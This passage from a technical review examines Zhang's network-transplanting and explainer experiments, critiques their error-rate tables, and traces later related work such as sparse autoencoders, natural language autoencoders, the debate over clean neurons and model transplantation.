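$$3a + c = 1, \qquad 3b + d = 3$$

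The swap satisfies them, but so does $a = \tfrac13$, $b = 0$, $c = 0$, $d = 3$. That adapter leaves the channels in the wrong order and only changes their sizes. Its first score is correct, but its second is $\tfrac13 p + 6q$.

The gradient of the second score adds

$$a + 2c = 2, \qquad b + 2d = 1$$

Now the swap is the only solution. Doubling the first gradient would have added no information, because the new equations have to be independent of the old ones. Two random output gradients almost always give independent equations, because they mix the two scores in different proportions.

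When a classifier outputs a single score, a random number at its output can only rescale the same gradient, so variety in the gradients has to come from another source. In their first experiment, Zhang's group varied where ReLU blocked the gradient. In the second, they started from a 7 × 7 grid of random numbers, as if the classifier gave 49 scores.

### Rejoining a network to itself

In Experiment 1, the group inserted an adapter into a trained VGG-16 classifier and trained only the adapter. They also shuffled the channels reaching it, so the adapter had to handle a 64-channel version of the swap. Bansal and colleagues note that reordering the units is enough to stop two otherwise identical networks from fitting together.

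In Experiment 2, the group transplanted category modules from cat, cow, horse and sheep classifiers to the task module of a dog classifier, using three-layer adapters. In both experiments, the baseline was direct learning, which trains the adapter on the task loss alone. The table gives average error rates in percent.

| Labelled photographs | Exp. 1, one layer: direct | Exp. 1, one layer: back-distillation | Exp. 1, three layers: direct | Exp. 1, three layers: back-distillation | Exp. 2: direct | Exp. 2: back-distillation |
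|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.79 | 1.65 | 8.66 | 2.37 | 15.72 | 7.09 |
| 50 | 14.84 | 1.65 | 11.96 | 3.40 | 19.07 | 11.98 |
| 20 | 25.98 | 1.55 | 25.15 | 5.77 | 36.08 | 27.96 |
| 10 | 38.76 | 1.65 | 33.92 | 11.65 | 39.31 | 38.66 |
| 0 | – | 1.75 | – | 49.90 | – | – |

The group's headline result is that back-distillation with no labelled photographs beat direct learning with 100, by 1.75% to 9.79%. This result is for the one-layer adapter in Experiment 1, where $f$ and $g_S$ had been parts of the same network and $g_S$ was identical to $g_T$. A perfect adapter therefore existed, and the adapter only had to restore the original channel order. The intact networks had an average error rate of about 1.8%, so back-distillation recovered almost all of their accuracy and left little room for labelled photographs to improve it. This is good evidence that the algorithm can recover a lost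 alignment, but the experiment didn't test it on a new category or an unfamiliar task module.

With a three-layer adapter and no labels, the error rate was 49.90%, which is chance. Zhang and colleagues said that the extra parameters needed stronger supervision and that training had found a "biased short-cut solution". This may have happened because of how they computed pseudo-gradients. In this experiment, the pseudo-gradient passed through the adapter's ReLUs unchanged, so it reflected only the combined effect of the three layers. If one layer reverses the sign of every feature and the next reverses it back, the pseudo-gradient is still correct, but when the network processes a photograph, the ReLU between those layers turns all the negative numbers into zeros and erases the photograph's information. Just ten labelled photographs brought the error rate down to 11.65%, perhaps because the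 task loss penalises such a solution.

### Joining different networks

Experiment 2 is a fairer test, and its results are weaker. With 100 labelled photographs, back-distillation more than halved the baseline's error rate, from 15.72% to 7.09%. The four intact classifiers averaged about 1.2%, so the transplanted versions still made about six times as many errors. With ten photographs, the rates were 38.66% and 39.31%. The individual error rates are consistent with 194 test photographs for each animal, in which case the two methods would differ by five photographs out of 776.

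Zhang and colleagues tested transplanting without labels only in Experiment 1. They repeated the main result in their 2019 extended abstract but left out Experiment 2.

Experiment 3 concerned segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel as animal or background. The group transplanted the same four kinds of category module to the segmentation module of a dog network, using one-layer adapters. They added a second baseline, ordinary distillation from the teacher's outputs. The table gives the average percentage of pixels labelled correctly.

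| Labelled photographs | Direct learning | Ordinary distillation | Back-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.63 | 78.35 | 87.97 |
| 50 | 75.34 | 76.01 | 87.30 |
| 20 | 75.15 | 75.04 | 86.66 |
| 10 | 74.99 | 75.09 | 85.32 |

Back-distillation beat direct learning by 10 to 12 percentage points at every sample size. With ten photographs, it did better than either baseline with 100. It still mislabelled more than twice as many pixels as the fully trained networks, which labelled about 95% correctly.

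The baselines may have learned almost nothing. For cows, both scored 74.74% with 10 photographs and 74.82% with 20. A network that labels every pixel as background can score about 75% if the cow fills a quarter of the picture.

If that is what happened, Experiment 3 is the best support for the forgotten-space account. A shortage of labels is a less convincing explanation here than in classification, because each photograph has a label for every pixel and the adapter had only 4,096 weights, not counting its constants. Ordinary distillation, which also passes its gradient back through the fixed task module, did no better.

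### Similar and dissimilar categories

The dog modules were called "generic", although they had learned from only one category. The group chose them because dogs had the most training photographs. In a further test, the group trained task modules on eight categories: aeroplanes, bicycles, birds, boats and the four mammals other than the one being transplanted.

Classification improved, and with 100 labelled photographs back-distillation's average error rate was 4.64%, compared with 7.09% for the dog module. Direct learning stayed at about 16%. With 20 photographs, segmentation accuracy fell from 86.66% to 80.14% of pixels.

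Zhang and colleagues suggested that varied categories can make a task module's features more general but can also lead it to ignore details of mammals. The new modules had also learned from three additional mammals, so the test cannot separate the effect of dissimilar categories from the effect of more categories. Still, this test came closest of the experiments to the proposed design, in which one task module serves many kinds of object.

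### Forgetting, scale and the meaning of a module

Keeping the modules fixed prevents catastrophic forgetting, but it also stops the shared task module from learning anything from cats. The group suggested fine-tuning the modules once a transplant net had grown, which would remove the guarantee against forgetting. They left open whether fine-tuning on a few photographs would make the modules more or less general.

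There is much less evidence for a universal network. The experiments covered five mammals and two tasks, and tested each transplant separately. Each pairing of category and task needs its own adapter, and back-distillation needs a trained teacher for each adapter. The group proposed that people link the modules by hand for each application. A user who does not know what a photograph shows would have to try every category module and compare the scores. The group did not test whether scores from different paths are comparable.

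Modularity makes a transplant net easier to manage. If the net outlines cats badly, an engineer knows which part to replace and can reuse the others. But the engineer knows this from having labeled each part, and back-distillation does not make the filters inside the parts any less mixed.

Even the label "cat module" may be an overstatement, because the module has only two convolutional layers, and the simple patterns that such low layers detect are not specific to cats. According to Csiszárik and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found that they could often join shallow layers to a network trained for a different task, which suggests that these layers' features are fairly general.

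The adapters were also large enough that they might have learned useful features of their own. With 64 channels, the one-layer adapter in Experiment 1 had 36,864 weights, almost as many as the category module's 38,592, excluding bias terms. Bansal and colleagues checked for this problem in their own work by joining an untrained lower part to a trained upper one. The combination performed badly, especially when the join was high in the network. Zhang's joins were low, where this check is most needed. Repeating the transplants with an untrained cat module, or with a module from a horse network, would show how much the result depends on anything specific to cats.

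## What became of the two ideas?

The work that most clearly builds on the two proposals came from Zhang's own group, which published a new kind of explainer in 2019 and a conference version of transplanting in 2023. Researchers elsewhere have since built methods that resemble both proposals, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that Zhang influenced them. Two of the papers closest to transplanting cite none of his work.

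### A second explainer, for scores

In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, presented at the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), Chen, Chen and colleagues again left a trained performer unchanged and taught a second network to imitate it. Zhang was the corresponding author, and the paper cites the 2018 explainer as earlier work on distilling a CNN into interpretable features.

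The new explainer imitates the performer's score instead of its later features. It splits the score $\hat y$ into contributions from concepts such as "head" and "wing":

$$\hat y \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i$$

Here $y_i$ measures how strongly a separate detector responds to concept $i$ in the photograph, and $b$ is a constant. The explainer, a 152-layer network, computes new weights $\alpha_i$ for each photograph, so the head may count more when a bird is standing and the wing more when it is flying. In one example, the torso contributed 47.4% of a bird's score, the head 17.8% and the wing 7.1%. The legs and the joints between parts made up the rest.

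Many sets of weights can produce the same score. Suppose the score is 10, $b$ is zero, and the detectors give 2 for the head, 4 for the torso and 1 for the wing. Weights of 1, 1.75 and 1 give contributions of 2, 7 and 1, which add up to 10. But a weight of 5 on the head and zero on everything else also gives 10, and the whole score would then be attributed to the head. The 2018 explainer had to match two whole layers, so fewer such shortcuts were possible.

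Chen and colleagues found that explainers trained only to match the score did rely on very few concepts. They therefore added a second loss that pulls the weights towards rough estimates $w$, taken from the performer's gradients:

$$\text{Loss} = \Big(\hat y - b - \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\Big)^2 + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt t}\,\mathcal{L}(\alpha, w)$$

$\mathcal{L}(\alpha, w)$ measures how far the two sets of weights differ, $\beta$ is a constant and $t$ counts passes through the training photographs. The influence of $\mathcal{L}$ is strongest at the start and has halved by the fourth pass, so the rough estimates guide the explainer without determining its final answer.

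To test the explanations, the group switched off all of the performer's filters for one part of a dog, measured the fall in the score, and repeated this for the other parts. They scaled the falls to add up to the full score and treated them as the true contributions. The average error for a part was 16.4% of the score without the second loss and 8.9% with its stronger setting. This is good evidence because it comes from intervening in the performer. A second measure also improved, but it compared the explanations with the gradient estimates $w$, which the explainer had been trained to match.

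The explainers lost little accuracy on animals. For VGG-16, the explainer's score gave 95.6% correct answers, and the performer's gave 95.4%. But these performers were the group's interpretable CNNs, whose filters already stood for parts. A person had named the part for each filter. An ordinary VGG-16 had scored 98.66% on the same kind of test. The 2019 method kept the pairing of performer and explainer but dropped the step that turned mixed filters into part filters. It went back to performers that already had part filters but had lost accuracy in gaining them.

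A second experiment did use an ordinary VGG-16, trained to recognise 40 attributes of faces. The explainer accounted for each of four target attributes in terms of the other 39. Average accuracy fell from 90.2% to 87.4%, with the largest drop for "attractive", from 81.5% to 76.8%. Chen and colleagues treated such drops as a measure of what the chosen concepts could not explain.

The original explainer paper was apparently never published in full at a conference or in a journal. Chen and colleagues cited it as a preprint, and its only known conference appearance is the short abstract at the AAAI-19 workshop.

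### Transplanting in print

Transplanting did reach a conference, five years after the preprint. Zhang and Xu Cheng, who contributed equally, published *Network Transplanting for the Functionally Modular Architecture* with Yang, Wu and X. Wang at the 2023 Chinese Conference on Pattern Recognition and Computer Vision. Cheng and Wang were new to the team.

The design, including back-distillation, is the same, and so is the comparison with LEGO. The later abstract emphasizes continual learning more, the study of how networks can learn new things without losing old ones, and the references include newer work in that field. The abstract also repeats the claim that a module can move "with a few or even without sample annotations". In the 2018 experiments, the version without annotations worked only when the group rejoined a network to itself with a one-layer adapter.

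The paper clearly continues the 2018 work, but it cites neither preprint. A count of citations to the preprints would therefore leave out the paper that follows most directly from them.

### From parts to interactions

By then, Zhang's main interest had moved elsewhere. *神经网络的可解释性,从经验主义到数学建模(一篇icml)*, an article on the Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin, is a first-person introduction to a 2019 paper on language networks that Zhang wrote with Microsoft Research Asia and others. The article's title describes a change in interpretability research "from empiricism to mathematical modelling". Chen and colleagues describe the paper's method as using mutual information to measure how much of the input survives in a network's inner layers. The method needed no templates for what a meaningful feature should look like.

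Zhang's recent work explains a network's output through combinations of parts of its input. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026) divides each input into about ten pieces, such as patches of a photograph, and records the output with every possible selection of pieces masked. It then rewrites the output as a sum of AND and OR effects. An AND effect might add 2 to a bird score only if the patches with the beak and the wing are both visible. With ten pieces there are 2,048 possible effects and only 1,024 masked versions of the input, so some set of effects will always fit. The paper's finding is that few are needed. On average, between 10 and 79 effects mattered, depending on the network, and the 100 largest reproduced the outputs almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.997$). Zhang and colleagues contrast this approach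 with the study of neurons and say that the effects belong to the whole network "rather than being localized to specific neurons", whereas the 2018 proposals tied meanings to particular filters and modules.

### Rebuilding activations from readable pieces

The explainer's central test, rebuilding a network's features from pieces that people can understand, is now common in research on language models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer much as feature maps do in a CNN. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary:

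$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed list of numbers, and training pushes most of the amounts $a_i$ to zero, so only a few of the $d_i$ describe any one activation. A transcoder is similar but predicts a layer's output from its input, which makes it closer to Zhang's explainer.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to recover the activation from the description alone.

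| Method | What it rebuilds | From what pieces | What keeps the pieces readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's explainer | Two later layers | Part maps, plus an unrestricted track | Templates that reward one compact spot |
| Sparse autoencoder | The same activation | A few dictionary entries | Only a few entries are active at once |
| Transcoder | A layer's output | A few dictionary entries | Only a few entries are active at once |
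| Natural language autoencoder | The same activation | A short text | Early training on summaries, and a penalty for drifting from normal language |

All four methods leave the original network unchanged, but none explains it fully. Zhang's explainer sent the unexplained remainder through its ordinary track. A sparse autoencoder has no such track, so it loses whatever its dictionary misses. The loss can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that running a language model on activations rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Zhang's explainers had shown the same weakness in the single-animal tests.

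Natural language autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, while always guessing the average activation would recover none. The reconstruction test does not require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were usually right about the general theme but sometimes wrong about details. For a passage about a dynasty, for example, the text might name a king the passage never mentioned. The explainer's part maps carried a similar risk.

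Fraser-Taliente's group went further than Zhang's in checking for this. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, and the description of its activation suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The group changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model's rhyme changed to match. This shows that the description had at least partly captured something the model uses.

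The form of the explanation may matter most to users. Templates limit an explanation to compact parts. Sparsity avoids that limit, but someone must still work out what each dictionary entry means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the need for this work as a reason for the newer method, which produces text that anyone can read.

Little suggests that any of this descends from the explainer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not discuss the explainer in their account of related work. They name HyperSteer, which turns written instructions into changes in activations, as the closest precedent for the half of their system that reads text. Sparse autoencoders grew out of a separate debate about why single neurons in language models seemed to mix unrelated concepts.

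### Are single neurons clean after all?

That debate reopened in late 2026, and it bears on Zhang's premise that filters in ordinary CNNs mix several meanings. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for mixing. Cammarata had helped to gather some of that evidence and was among those who misread it. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition CNN, that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A "neuron" here is one channel of the feature maps, which Zhang calls a filter. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

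Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with more recent improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

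Two technical papers followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that some neurons do have several unrelated roles. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

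Not everyone accepts the broader conclusion. *MIT Technology Review* quoted Chris Potts of Stanford University as calling Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Tigges and colleagues had removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses from their model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, for each word or word fragment. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is clear, a person may therefore have to examine a great many of them to follow one prediction.

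The InceptionV1 results matter more for Zhang's premise than the results from language models. Cammarata found that the original architecture still produces messy upper layers when retrained. Zhang measured AlexNet and VGG-16, which are of a similar age, so the mixed filters his group described may have been real. But if better architecture alone can clean up a network, ordinary training does not inevitably produce mixed filters, and removing them may require neither a filter loss nor a second network.

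The two sides also define a clean neuron differently. A filter for V shapes does one thing by Cammarata's standard, but it would do badly on Zhang's score, which measured whether a filter matched a single labelled part such as the head. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% counts only unrelated contributions made at the same time. One of their examples is a neuron that adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the Gospel writer. A filter that responded to heads in one photograph and tails in another could pass their test and still be useless for locating heads.

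Cammarata's main complaint is that researchers have been studying second models trained to approximate a network when they could study the network directly. If Cammarata is right, the explainer's approach is less necessary.

### Later forms of transplanting

Transplanting also has later counterparts. In *Partial Network Cloning*, Ye, Liu and Wang (2023) copied part of one trained network into another without changing the weights of either part. None of their 55 references is by Zhang, so the method counts as a parallel development.

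Ye and colleagues reverse Zhang's design by moving upper layers instead of lower ones. The receiving network gains upper layers from the source network alongside its own, and both sets use the features from its existing lower layers. To choose which filters to copy, Ye and colleagues first hide patches of photographs, record how the source network responds, and keep the filters that best reproduce those responses for the wanted categories. They then try inserting the copied module at different depths, starting at the top. At each depth they train a small adapter and the final layers that produce the scores, and they keep the position that works best.

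In one test, a network that knew 50 of the categories in CIFAR-100 received ten more from a second network. Its accuracy over all 60 was 76.4%. Ordinary continual learning with distillation reached 66.7%, and training on all the data together reached 77.5%. Accuracy on the original 50 categories fell from 80.0% to 76.7%, probably because the network had more answers to choose from and its final layers had changed. Zhang's group had not tested transplants on many categories at once. But the cloning method used more data. It used 30% of the training set, or about 150 photographs per category, while Zhang's group used 10 to 100 photographs for each adapter.

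In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) moved layers between language models and announced "a new research area: model transplantation". Zhang's group had proposed transplanting parts between networks eight years earlier, but the paper cites nothing by Zhang either.

Their method involves no training. They run two models on the same problems, find the layers whose activations differ most, and copy those layers' weights from the stronger model into the weaker one. This is possible because the models are closely related, such as Gemma-2-2B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions, so layers with the same name have the same shape and their channels probably still line up. Zhang's adapters and back-distillation were meant for separately trained networks, whose channels do not match.

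The evidence for the new method is thin. Yoon and colleagues tested it on only 50 mathematics problems. Their headline result, a doubling of accuracy, was a rise from 6% to 12%, or three correct answers to six, when the models could write only 32 tokens (words or word fragments). With 512 tokens, the best transplant between the same two models, Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, raised accuracy from 36% to 40%, or by two problems. For each setting, they also tried five numbers of layers and reported the best one on the same 50 problems, which makes small gains likely even by chance.
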